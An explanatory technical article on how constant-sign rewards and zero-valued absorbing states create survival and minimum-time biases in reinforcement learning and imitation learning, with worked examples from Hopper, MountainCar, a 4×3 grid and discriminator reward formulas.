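# Survival and minimum-time biases of constant rewards in learning from demonstrations, and the role of absorbing states

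## What are episodes, absorbing states and learning from demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Usually a person writes the rule that produces the rewards. Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, starts instead from recordings of someone doing the task well. Some methods copy the recorded actions directly, while others work out a reward from the recordings and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on it.

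Rewards learned by such methods often have the same sign at every step, and that sign alone can influence what the agent does. If the rewards are always positive, the agent collects more by prolonging the episode, which is called survival bias. Always-negative rewards instead encourage it to end the episode as soon as possible, which is called minimum-time bias or, in some papers, termination bias. Both biases can arise regardless of the demonstrations, and both depend on what the agent receives after the episode ends. This is zero by convention, which most software implements with a single factor in one line of code.

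### Reward, return and value

Hopper, a standard test task in this field, uses a simulated one-legged robot. It comes with Gymnasium, a software library that gives many simulated tasks a common interface. The nonprofit Farama Foundation maintains the library, and *Gymnasium* (2024) describes its design.

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, joined by three hinges. The *state* is the situation at one step. In Hopper, the agent sees the state as 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the three joint angles, and six velocities. They leave out horizontal position, so a hop at the second metre looks the same as a hop at the twentieth. An *action* in Hopper is three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at the hinges. The agent learns a *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with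 certain probabilities.

Each step covers 0.008 seconds of simulated time and gives a *reward* of 1 for being upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty of at most 0.003 for large torques. So a Hopper moving at two metres per second gets about 3 per step, and one standing still gets about 1. The episode ends when the torso, which starts at a height of 1.25 metres, sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way. If neither happens, the simulator stops after 1000 steps, or eight seconds.

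The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the *return*, which Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write in the usual way as

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. It makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. A Hopper that earns 3 per step forever has a return of 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. If it falls after ten steps, its return is about 29.

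The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its current policy. A steady mid-hop state might have a value near 300, while a state in which the robot is already toppling might have a value near 29, even though both give about the same reward on the next step. This gap makes it possible to learn to balance, because a drop in value identifies a bad action long before the robot falls.

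Most algorithms estimate values from single steps. The agent starts in state s, receives reward r, lands in state s', and moves its estimate V(s) towards a *target*:

y = r + γV(s')

The value of this state should equal the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The next state's value in this target is itself an estimate, so the algorithm uses one estimate to improve another, which is called *bootstrapping*. Some algorithms instead estimate a value for each pair of state and action, called the Q-value, but the target has the same form.

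### What comes after the end

Hopper is an *episodic* task because a fall ends it. Tasks with no natural end, such as keeping a chemical process at the right temperature, are called *continuing* tasks. Marlos Machado, in lecture slides for a University of Alberta course, gives two reasons why one formula does not fit both kinds of task as they stand. Rewards in an episodic task strictly need an extra index for the episode, and the return is a finite sum in episodic tasks but an infinite sum in continuing ones. Dropping the index is mostly harmless. For the sums, the textbook solution is to add an *absorbing state*.

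An absorbing state leads only to itself, whatever the agent does. When Hopper falls, the robot mathematically enters this extra state and stays there for ever, collecting a reward of zero at each step. The infinite sum then equals the finite one, since the steps after the fall add nothing. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), a paper on imitation learning, sets up its notation this way.

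No simulator runs those endless empty steps. Their total value is easy to work out in advance. If the absorbing state pays c per step, its value V_abs must satisfy V_abs = c + γV_abs, which gives V_abs = c/(1 − γ). With c = 0 the value is 0, and the target for the last step of an episode shrinks from r + γV(s') to r. Programmers fold both cases into one line:

y = r + γ(1 − done)V(s')

Here *done* is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − done) sets the reward c to zero, although c does not appear in the line. This is easy to miss because the factor looks like just a way to avoid evaluating a state that does not exist.

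Suppose Hopper's absorbing state gave a reward of 3 per step, the same as hopping at two metres per second. The target at the moment of the fall would be 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300, so the robot would lose no reward by falling. With c = 0, the target is 3. Hopper's reward has no separate term for a fall, so the whole penalty of about 297 comes from the difference between the robot's reward while it is up and its reward in the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that many imitation and inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also assign zero reward to the absorbing state, often implicitly, even though their other rewards come from data.

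### Termination and truncation

An episode can also stop for a reason unrelated to the task. Hopper episodes are limited to 1000 steps because a competent robot could otherwise hop forever. A robot that reaches the limit has not fallen and would keep earning reward if the simulation continued. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes *termination* from *truncation*. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a terminal state defined as part of the task, such as a fall or a success. It is truncated when an outside condition, usually a time limit, ends it.

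The correct target differs between termination and truncation. After termination there is no future reward, so the target is r. After truncation there would have been more reward, so the target is r + γV(s'). Code that sets done to 1 in both cases creates a false absorbing state at the time limit. For the Hopper that earns 3 per step, the target for a good mid-hop state is about 300 halfway through the episode. At step 1000 the same state, described by the same 11 numbers, gets a target of 3. The agent does not observe the time step, so its estimate drifts to some average of the two.

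Treating a time limit as a termination makes states look worse than they are when rewards are positive, and better than they are when rewards are negative. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock its way up a hill and gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the flag. If the car never arrives, its true value is −100 at γ = 0.99. But if the code treats the time limit as a termination, the target at the last step is −1, as though the car had reached the flag.

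Pardo and colleagues also describe a subtler problem. To an agent that cannot observe the time, a timeout looks like a random termination whose probability depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, that state seems to end the episode with probability 1/T, but if it always moves away, the probability seems to be zero. The environment's rules therefore appear to change as the policy changes. This especially harms algorithms that store old experience and reuse it. In a small maze with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, performance fell quickly as the store grew. Once the agent kept the second term of the target at timeouts, the size of the store made almost no difference.

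Their remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the timeout is a true termination, and the agent needs the remaining time as an input. In one of their toy problems, the agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, which an agent without a clock cannot learn. Hopper agents with a clock and a limit of 300 steps learned to throw themselves forward just before the end, because they fell too late to lose any reward. Agents without a clock, trained with no discounting, sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

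In other tasks the time limit is there only for convenience in training, and the agent should keep bootstrapping when it reaches the limit, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping. A Hopper agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. I take that as strong evidence that the false absorbing state, not the short episodes, had held such agents back.

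The mistake was common for years. Older versions of the library returned a single done flag for both kinds of ending and recorded the cause in a separate field. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a well-known algorithm, handled the difference correctly in July 2022. Since version 0.26, the library has returned two flags, *terminated* and *truncated*, and the correct line of code uses (1 − terminated). The maintainers rejected designs that would have let old code run unchanged, because then nobody would have noticed the error.

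Whether the end of an episode is flagged as termination or truncation is partly up to whoever defines the task. *Handling Time Limits* gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, but in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, leaving the track counts as termination.

### How common tasks end

Tasks differ in whether ending early is good or bad. The Farama Foundation documents how episodes end and what reward each step gives for the best-known tasks in *Walker2D*, *Humanoid*, *Cart Pole*, *Mountain Car*, *Half Cheetah* and *Crossing*, a family of small grid mazes from its MiniGrid collection. The time limits below for robomimic, a set of robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, come from *RoboFFT* (2026), a paper on improving robot policies after imitation.

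| Task | What ends the episode early | Time limit (steps) | Built-in payment per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Failure: torso too low or tilted too far | 1000 | +1 |
| Walker2d | Failure: torso too low, too high or tilted too far | 1000 | +1 |
| Humanoid | Failure: torso height outside 1.0 to 2.0 | 1000 | +5 |
| CartPole | Failure: pole more than 12° from upright, or cart off the track | 500 | +1 |
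| MountainCar | Success: car reaches the flag | 200 | −1 |
| robomimic | Success, if the user marks it as an ending | 300 (Lift, Can), 400 (Square), 800 (Transport) | None; sparse reward for success |
| HalfCheetah | Nothing | 1000 | None |
| MiniGrid with lava | Success at the goal, or failure in the lava | Adjustable | None; success pays less the longer it takes, failure pays 0 |

The rewards in the last column depend on what an early end means. Where it means failure, the designers give the agent a positive reward for continuing, and in MountainCar, where it means success, they give it a negative reward for every step. CartPole also has an optional reward of 0 per step and −1 at the step that ends the episode in failure, so a survival task does not need a positive bonus.

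According to robomimic's *robosuite Datasets*, the script that prepares the demonstrations can write the done flag when the task succeeds or only at the end of the recording. This option determines which states a learner treats as the entrance to an absorbing state. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes many manipulation tasks as having absorbing states that represent success. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) classifies the robomimic tasks as minimum-time tasks and Hopper and Walker as survival tasks.

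HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose episodes do not end when it falls, has a *fixed horizon*, meaning that every episode lasts equally long. The other tasks have a *variable horizon*. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, early endings tend to speed up training because the agent wastes less time in situations where it has already failed or succeeded. Users can also switch off Hopper's early ending, which gives the same robot, under the same physics, a fixed horizon.

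### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

*Behavioural cloning* trains a model on pairs of state and action from the demonstrations, so that it predicts the demonstrator's action in a given state. It uses no reward, return or value target, and the order of the steps need not matter, so the absorbing state plays no part. Its weakness is drift, in which a small error takes the agent to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where its next prediction is worse. How much this reduces success depends on the task. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the paper behind robomimic, a cloned policy with a memory of past steps was trained on 200 demonstrations per task on a real robot arm. It succeeded in 96.7% of trials at lifting an object and 73.3% at moving a can, but in only 3.3% at hanging up a tool.

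*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the demonstrator's goal by looking for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores well. It then trains a policy on that reward, often alternating between the two steps. This is useful because a goal can carry over to states that the demonstrations do not cover. However, more than one reward function can fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour equally good, including the demonstrator's, so each method needs a further principle to choose among the candidates. The policy is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so this step again involves value targets and their treatment of the end of the episode.

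*Adversarial imitation learning* trains an agent to behave indistinguishably from the demonstrator, without searching for the true goal. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, on steps from both the agent and the demonstrator. The discriminator's output D(s,a) is the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator (some papers label the classes the other way round). The agent earns reward for steps that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's, improves its policy, and produces new steps on which the discriminator trains again. If the agent matches the demonstrator exactly and the discriminator sees equal numbers of steps from each, its optimal output is one half everywhere.

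Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL can learn most of the simulated robot tasks from as few as 200 recorded steps, taken from four demonstrations, but can need up to 25 million steps of the agent's own practice. They also note that researchers usually keep only every twentieth step of the recordings to make the problem harder, and that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete.

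In GAIL's usual form, the discriminator scores only the steps before an episode ends. It never receives the absorbing state as input, so that state's reward stays at the zero assigned by the value target. Someone who writes a reward by hand can choose its level relative to that zero. Hopper's reward, for example, includes +1 for staying upright. When the reward comes from a discriminator, its level and sign depend on the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward.

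## Why does a constant reward favour surviving or finishing quickly?

The simplest reward that ignores the demonstrations is a constant given at every step until the episode ends. A learner can raise its return from this reward only by changing how long its episodes last, so this case isolates the effect of the reward's sign.

### The return from a constant reward

Suppose the agent gets a reward of c at each of T steps and then enters the absorbing state, which pays a per step for ever. The first T rewards add up to c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). The absorbing state is worth a/(1 − γ) on entry, and the agent enters it T steps from now, so that amount shrinks by a factor of γ^T. Adding the two parts and rearranging gives

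G = a/(1 − γ) + (c − a)(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The second contains 1 − γ^T, which grows with T, so whether a longer episode is better depends only on the sign of c − a. The table gives the return for three episode lengths at γ = 0.99.

| Reward per step, c | Absorbing reward, a | T = 20 | T = 100 | T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18.2 | 63.4 | 100.0 |
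| −1 | 0 | −18.2 | −63.4 | −100.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 181.8 | 136.6 | 100.0 |

The first two rows show survival bias and minimum-time bias. In the last row, the agent does best by ending the episode quickly, even though every reward it receives is positive. The usual statement that positive rewards favour survival therefore relies on the convention a = 0. Under that convention, the size of c doesn't affect the ranking of episodes, so a reward of 0.001 per step puts them in the same order as a reward of 1000.

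One more step at the end of an episode of length T changes the return by (c − a)γ^T. With γ = 0.99, c = 1 and a = 0, that is 0.82 after 20 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.00004 after 1000. The incentive to survive grows as the end of the episode gets closer, because the agent chooses again at every step and T always counts from the present. A Hopper that is about to topple may have about five steps left, and if it can recover and stay up, its return rises from about 5 to 100. A learner that receives −1 per step has almost no reason to hurry until it gets close to the exit. If the exit is 1000 steps away, a detour of 100 steps lowers its return by only 0.003.

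Learned rewards are rarely constant, but a reward that is positive at every step has part of the same effect. Continuing from any state is worth more than zero, the value of stopping, so an agent that can choose between ending the episode and continuing will continue. It need not choose the longest episode available, however. With a discount factor of 0.99, 20 steps at a reward of 3 give a return of 54.6, while 1000 steps at 0.5 give only 50.

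### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number k to every reward doesn't change the order of the policies if the task is endless or has a fixed horizon. In an endless task, every policy's return rises by k/(1 − γ). With a fixed horizon of H steps, every return rises by k(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ).

If the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends, adding a constant k to every reward changes each policy's return by k(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), where T is the episode length under that policy. The added k acts as a second reward, which favours surviving if k is positive and finishing quickly if k is negative.

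In the Hopper example, γ is again 0.99, and the agent receives a reward of 3 per step for hopping and 1 for standing still.

| Behaviour | Original reward | 1 less per step | 2 less per step | 4 less per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops for ever | 300 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Stands still for ever | 100 | 0 | −100 | −300 |
| Hops for ten steps, then falls | 29 | 19 | 10 | −10 |

Subtracting 4 from the reward at each step makes falling the best of the three, and falling sooner would be better still. With the smaller shifts, hopping for ever still ranks first, but the other two rows swap places. This could matter in training, because an agent that has not yet discovered steady hopping can only choose between those two. When 1 is subtracted at each step, it earns more reward by lunging forward and falling than by keeping its balance.

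With Hopper's early ending switched off, each shift moves all returns by the same amount, and no order changes.

### Why the shift is not harmless shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal, a practice called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which additions are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the agent receives, for each move from s to s', the extra reward

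F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over an episode, these extra rewards almost entirely cancel. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. If the absorbing state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot change that amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can lead to a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

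They do allow a positive linear transformation, which they describe as familiar from utility theory, where adding a constant to the utility of every outcome changes no preference. In an episodic task, the outcome is the whole episode and its utility is the return, so adding 5 to every return changes no preference. But adding 5 to every reward can change preferences, because it adds more to the returns of longer episodes.

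A potential can imitate a constant shift up to the last step. Give every ordinary state the potential −c/(1 − γ). The extra reward for a move between two ordinary states is then

F = −γc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) = c

as desired. On the last step, however, the agent moves to the absorbing state, whose potential is zero, and F = c/(1 − γ). For c = 1 and γ = 0.99, safe shaping pays 1 on each ordinary step and 100 on the last one. The total is 100 whether the episode lasts 20 steps or 1000. For c = −1, the agent pays 1 per step and a final bill of 100, so it saves nothing by finishing early.

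An ordinary constant reward gives c on the last step instead of c/(1 − γ). Discounted back to the start, the shortfall is cγ^T/(1 − γ). This is the only part of the return that depends on T, so it accounts for the whole bias. The designer could also give the absorbing state the same potential as all the others, −c/(1 − γ). The reward there would then be c per step for ever, which is the case a = c in the third row of the first table.

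The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the formula with a condition on the absorbing state that matters only when γ = 1. Without discounting, a constant potential adds no reward, because F = Φ − Φ = 0. Potential differences also cancel around any closed loop, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it, whereas a constant reward of 1 adds 1 to the return at every step. According to Ng and colleagues, some well-known "bugs" in shaping arise from rewards that no potential can produce. Kostrikov and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues' paper with an early description of looping, which they reproduce for a positive imitation reward in an example with three states.

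Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can still affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates throughout training as adding the potential to the initial Q-values instead. So a reward of −1 per step with a final penalty of 100 has the same effect on learning as raising the initial Q-values by 100 instead. An agent with such high initial values tends to try new actions, because its estimates for the actions it has already taken have fallen. The per-step penalty therefore encourages exploration, and without the final penalty it also changes which policy is best.

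### A penalty per step and a prize at the end

MountainCar charges 1 per step, while many other tasks give nothing until success and then a reward of 1. If the episode can end in only one way, the two rewards rank policies identically, as long as γ is below 1. With c = −1 and a = 0, the return is

G = −1/(1 − γ) + γ^T/(1 − γ)

When T is random, the policy with the highest expected return is the one with the highest E[γ^T], the average of γ^T over the possible finishing times. A single reward of 1 on the last step has a discounted value of γ^(T−1), which averages to E[γ^T]/γ. Since γ is constant, this reward ranks the policies in the same order.

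*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) compares the two rewards under the names action-penalty and goal-reward representation. Both favour the shortest path to the goal when γ is below 1. Without discounting, only the action penalty does, because it still adds up to −T. The goal reward is worth 1 however late the agent collects it, so a learner given that reward has no reason to prefer a path of ten steps to one of a thousand.

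The same algebra, with the signs reversed, applies to survival. CartPole's optional reward, 0 per step and −1 on failure, gives a return of −γ^(T−1) when failure occurs at step T. It therefore ranks policies in the same order as the standard reward of +1 per step, provided that episodes end only in failure and reaching a time limit is not treated as an ending.

Two rewards can produce the same rankings and still differ in how easy they are to learn from. Koenig considers Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values, in the case where all estimates start at zero and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. With only a prize at the goal, every estimate stays at zero until the agent first arrives, so it wanders at random until then, and the average time to reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. With −1 per step, the estimate for an action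 drops as soon as the agent tries it, which pushes the agent towards actions it has not tried. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, by Koenig and Simmons, proves that switching to this reward makes the problem tractable, as does changing the initial estimates.

A negative constant reward makes an agent search more systematically, even when it has no information about where the goal is. This advantage is unrelated to which policy is best.

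### A taste for gambling

When finishing times are random, "as soon as possible" and "as late as possible" are only loose descriptions. A learner that receives −1 per step maximises E[γ^T], which is different from minimising the average finishing time T. The curve γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens, so finishing some number of steps early raises the return more than finishing the same number of steps late lowers it.

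Suppose one policy always finishes in 100 steps, while another takes either 10 or 190 steps with equal probability, so both average 100. At γ = 0.99, γ^T is 0.366 for the first policy and averages 0.526 for the second. With a reward of −1 per step, their expected returns are −63.4 and −47.4, so the learner prefers the second. It would also prefer the second policy to any policy with a fixed finishing time of 64 steps or more.

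A learner rewarded +1 per step gets the same returns with the opposite sign, 63.4 for the certain 100 steps and 47.4 for the gamble. It prefers predictable survival and will accept a shorter average episode to get it. For example, a certain 70 steps gives a return of 50.52, while an even chance of ending after one step or lasting forever gives 50.50 on average. The learner narrowly prefers the 70 steps, although the average length of the alternative is infinite.

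Discounting can also be interpreted as a risk of death, which Koenig describes as one of its two standard interpretations. Suppose the agent dies with probability 1 − γ after every action, a risk of 1% at γ = 0.99. Then γ^T is the probability that it survives T steps. A −1 learner maximises its chance of finishing before it dies, while a +1 learner minimises that chance. The −1 learner therefore has good reason to try a fast route that may fail.

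Koenig's smallest example compares two plans with a discount factor of 0.5. The risky plan reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches it. The safe plan always reaches it in three steps. The risky plan scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the safe plan scores 0.5³ = 0.125, so the learner chooses the risky plan despite its even chance of never reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner would choose the risky plan only if the safe plan took at least 70 steps.

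That example depends on dead ends. Koenig proves that if the goal remains reachable from every state, the plan with the highest score always reaches it eventually. The learner may still take risks that affect how long it takes to get there.

How strongly the agent prefers risky plans depends on how long the task is relative to 1/(1 − γ). A planning problem with toy blocks, also from Koenig's thesis, illustrates this. The agent must build a stack of three blocks coloured black, white and black. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving a block takes one minute, but nine times out of ten the gripper drops it on the table. One plan always takes six minutes. Another takes 21 minutes on average but can finish in three.

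The certain plan is the best of all plans when the discount factor per minute is above about 0.39, and the plan that averages 21 minutes is the best only when it is below about 0.01. Discount factors in common use are far higher. At γ = 0.99, the effect is negligible for a task that lasts a few steps but larger for episodes of 100 steps or more. For example, the gamble between 10 and 190 steps is worth the same as a certain finish in 64 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 shrinks the effect, and the equivalent certain finish becomes 96 steps.

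People mostly do not share this preference. Economists call a choice with a fixed prize and a random payment date a time lottery. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020) points out that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must be risk seeking over such lotteries, and reports that almost all subjects in an experiment with real incentives violated this. The experiment was about payments, not robot control, but it gives a reason to doubt that a human demonstrator chose between a steady method and an erratic one as a constant-reward learner would.

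### One constant and several exits

A constant reward of the right sign suits MountainCar, where episodes end early only when the agent succeeds, and Hopper, where they end early only when it falls. It doesn't help when episodes can end early in either success or failure, because the episode length T doesn't indicate which occurred.

A robot is 5 steps from a cliff and 30 steps from a goal, and it receives a reward of −1 per step without discounting. Walking off the cliff gives a return of −5 and reaching the goal gives −30, so the robot walks off the cliff. It chooses the goal only if reaching it adds a bonus of more than 25. Discounting raises the required bonus. At γ = 0.99 the two returns are −4.9 and −26.0, which differ by only 21.1, but the bonus arrives on the 30th step and is discounted by about a quarter, so it must exceed about 28.3.

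With +1 per step, the robot avoids both the cliff and the goal. If it can stay in place forever, its return is 100 at γ = 0.99, so it will enter the goal only for a bonus of more than 99. Without discounting, no finite bonus is enough. When the robot hovers near the goal, the bonus may be too small by a factor of a hundred, though a designer might conclude that it is only slightly too small.

### The 4×3 grid world

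Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence illustrates all of this with a small grid of four columns and three rows, with a wall in the second square of the middle row. The agent starts at the bottom left. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that runs into a wall stays where it is.

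Every other square gives the same step reward, and there is no discounting. In the course notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) lists how the best policy changes with the step reward.

| Step reward | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Goes along the bottom row and out through the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest way to the +1 exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the −1 exit |
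| −0.04 | Goes up the left side and along the top, and returns to that route even from the bottom right corner |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Heads for the +1 exit but makes no move that could slip into the −1 exit |
| Above 0 | Never leaves |

In the gaps between these intervals, the best policy is something in between. When the penalty per step exceeds 1.6284, the penalty for extra steps outweighs the difference of 2 between the exits. The −1 exit is four moves from the start and the +1 exit is five, so if moves never slipped, the agent would switch exits at a penalty of 2 per step. Slips increase the expected penalty of the longer route, and some of them end in the −1 exit anyway, so the agent switches at a smaller penalty.

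In the fourth row, the penalty per step is so small that the agent takes extra steps to stay safe. Directly to the left of the −1 exit, it pushes against the inner wall until it slips up or down, which takes five attempts on average. In the corner below the −1 exit, it pushes against the bottom wall until it slips left, which takes ten on average. With a step reward of −0.02, those ten steps reduce the return by 0.2, but the agent avoids any chance of losing 2.

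Once the step reward is above zero, the agent can collect more by staying in the grid than the 1 it would get for exiting. In most squares, every direction is equally good. Next to an exit, the agent moves away or into a wall to avoid leaving.

Changing the rewards does not affect the best policy if it adds the same amount to the total for every episode. In *MDP*, Hahsler solves the same grid with a step reward of −0.04 but does not apply it to the move that reaches an exit. Every episode has exactly one such move, so its total is 0.04 higher than in Gao's notes. The value of the starting square is therefore 0.745 rather than 0.705, all the other squares differ by the same 0.04, and the best policy is identical. Adding 0.05 to every ordinary step instead makes the step reward +0.01, and the agent then stays in the grid for ever.

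## Which imitation rewards have a built-in sign?

Several common formulas for turning a discriminator's output into a reward produce rewards of only one sign, so the agent gets either a bonus or a penalty at every step, however well it imitates.

### What D stands for

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual formulas with D as the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and notes that the original GAIL paper uses the opposite meaning. Some papers mix the two conventions. For example, the training objective printed by Kostrikov and colleagues trains the discriminator to output values near 1 for the agent's steps, but their reward formulas treat a high D as good imitation.

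Such a mix-up reverses what the agent learns from the demonstrations but doesn't change the reward's sign. For any D between 0 and 1, −log(1−D) is positive and log D is negative. Suppose a programmer copies −log(1−D) into code where D is the probability that the data came from the agent. The reward is then highest when the agent is easy to tell apart from the demonstrator, but it still has a survival bias. On a task like Hopper, the agent may learn to stay upright anyway, which would make the mistake hard to notice.

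Below, D is always the demonstrator's probability and logarithms are natural unless stated otherwise.

### Rewards from a discriminator

Some formulas are simpler in terms of the *logit*, h = ln D − ln(1−D), which is the discriminator network's output before a final function converts it to a probability. The logit is zero at D = 1/2, negative below that and positive above it.

| Reward | Range | At D = 0.1 | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.9 | Bias |
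|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1−D) | 0 to ∞ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Survival |
| ln D | −∞ to 0 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Minimum-time |
| ln D − ln(1−D) = h | −∞ to ∞ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Varies with D |
| D | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Survival |
| e^D | 1 to 2.72 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | Survival |
| −1/D | −∞ to −1 | −10 | −2 | −1.11 | Minimum-time |
| −h·e^h | −∞ to 0.37 | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 | Varies with D |

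The original GAIL reward, −ln(1−D), is never negative, so an agent that imitates badly gets almost no reward but is not penalized. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that such a reward cannot represent a task in which the agent should finish as quickly as possible, because that requires a penalty for time. The reward ln D is never positive, so it cannot represent a bonus for surviving.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how common ln D is. Kostrikov and colleagues describe it as a frequent choice for tasks with a per-step penalty, and Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) also call it common in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Orsini and colleagues call it a natural choice but say they had not seen it in the literature.

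The reward h comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL. It can be positive or negative, but in practice its sign depends on how well the agent performs.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared the first six formulas in the table and two additional positive ones, D² and √D. Each agent learned from five demonstration episodes. A normalised score of about 1 matches the demonstrator. With D as the reward, agents scored 1.01 on Hopper and 1.08 on Walker2d. With e^D they scored only 0.56 and 0.24, although both rewards are positive and rise with D.

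The two rewards differ in their minimum value. When the discriminator confidently assigns a step to the agent, the reward is about 0 under D but about 1 under e^D. The reward e^D is therefore a constant bonus of 1 plus an informative part between 0 and 1.72, and the constant makes up a large share of the agent's total reward. Wang suspects that this guaranteed reward damages learning early in training. Even if a positive reward suits a survival task, too large a constant can obscure the part of the reward that comes from the demonstrations.

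The last formula in the table, −h·e^h, belongs to a variant called FAIRL. This reward is slightly positive when the discriminator classifies behaviour as the agent's (D < 1/2), peaks near D = 0.27 and becomes a rapidly growing penalty above D = 1/2. Orsini and colleagues found that it performed much worse than the other rewards they tried, and they suspect the cause is the exponential term, which can become very large.

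### Rewards without a discriminator

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) replaces the learned reward with two fixed values. It stores the demonstrations in the agent's memory with a reward of 1 on every step, and the agent's own experience with a reward of 0. Each training batch draws half its steps from each source.

As a SQIL agent improves, its memory contains the same step under both labels, and its value estimate settles on an average. If demonstrations and the agent's own experience are sampled equally, a step's average label is the fraction of its samples that come from demonstrations. A perfect discriminator would output the same number. For an agent that copies the demonstrator exactly, this number is 1/2. In a task small enough to count the steps, SQIL therefore behaves much like a learner whose reward is the discriminator's output D, which is never negative and so favours survival.

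SQIL's learning rule also favours continuing. It uses soft Q-learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. The target for a step contains ln Σ exp Q(s',a'), summed over the actions available in the next state. If four actions are equally good, this exceeds their shared Q-value by ln 4, about 1.39, which is more than the label on a demonstrated step. At γ = 0.99, choosing randomly among four actions forever with labels of 0 has a value of about 139, compared with 0 for the absorbing state.

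This makes the Lunar Lander results surprising, because a successful landing ends the episode. SQIL's best success rate was 88% from the demonstrator's starting position and 89% from a new one, compared with 89% and 93% for the demonstrator. Reddy and colleagues take their results on survival and landing tasks together as a sign that SQIL is not sensitive to the absorbing reward. The Lunar Lander results do show that an agent can learn to finish under a reward that is never negative. But the researchers did not vary SQIL's absorbing reward, so the evidence for insensitivity is indirect.

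Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, known as PWIL, base the reward on distance. They picture the demonstrator's steps as holes and the agent's steps as piles of earth. Each new pile goes into the nearest holes that still have room, and the cost c is the distance travelled times the amount moved. The reward is

r = 5 exp(−5Tc/√n)

where T is the episode's time horizon and n is the number of coordinates that describe a state and an action. Each pile has size 1/T, so Tc is the average distance that its earth travels. For Hopper, n is 11 + 3 = 14. An exact match gives a reward of 5. If every coordinate is off by a tenth of its standard deviation in the demonstrations, the reward is 3.0, and if every coordinate is off by a full standard deviation, it is 0.03.

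PWIL has a survival bias because its reward is always positive. It matches each of the agent's steps to the nearest expert state-action pairs that earlier steps haven't used up, which partly restrains the bias. An agent that repeats one movement uses up the nearby pairs, so its later steps are matched to more distant ones and earn less reward. But the reward never reaches zero, so another step always adds to the return.

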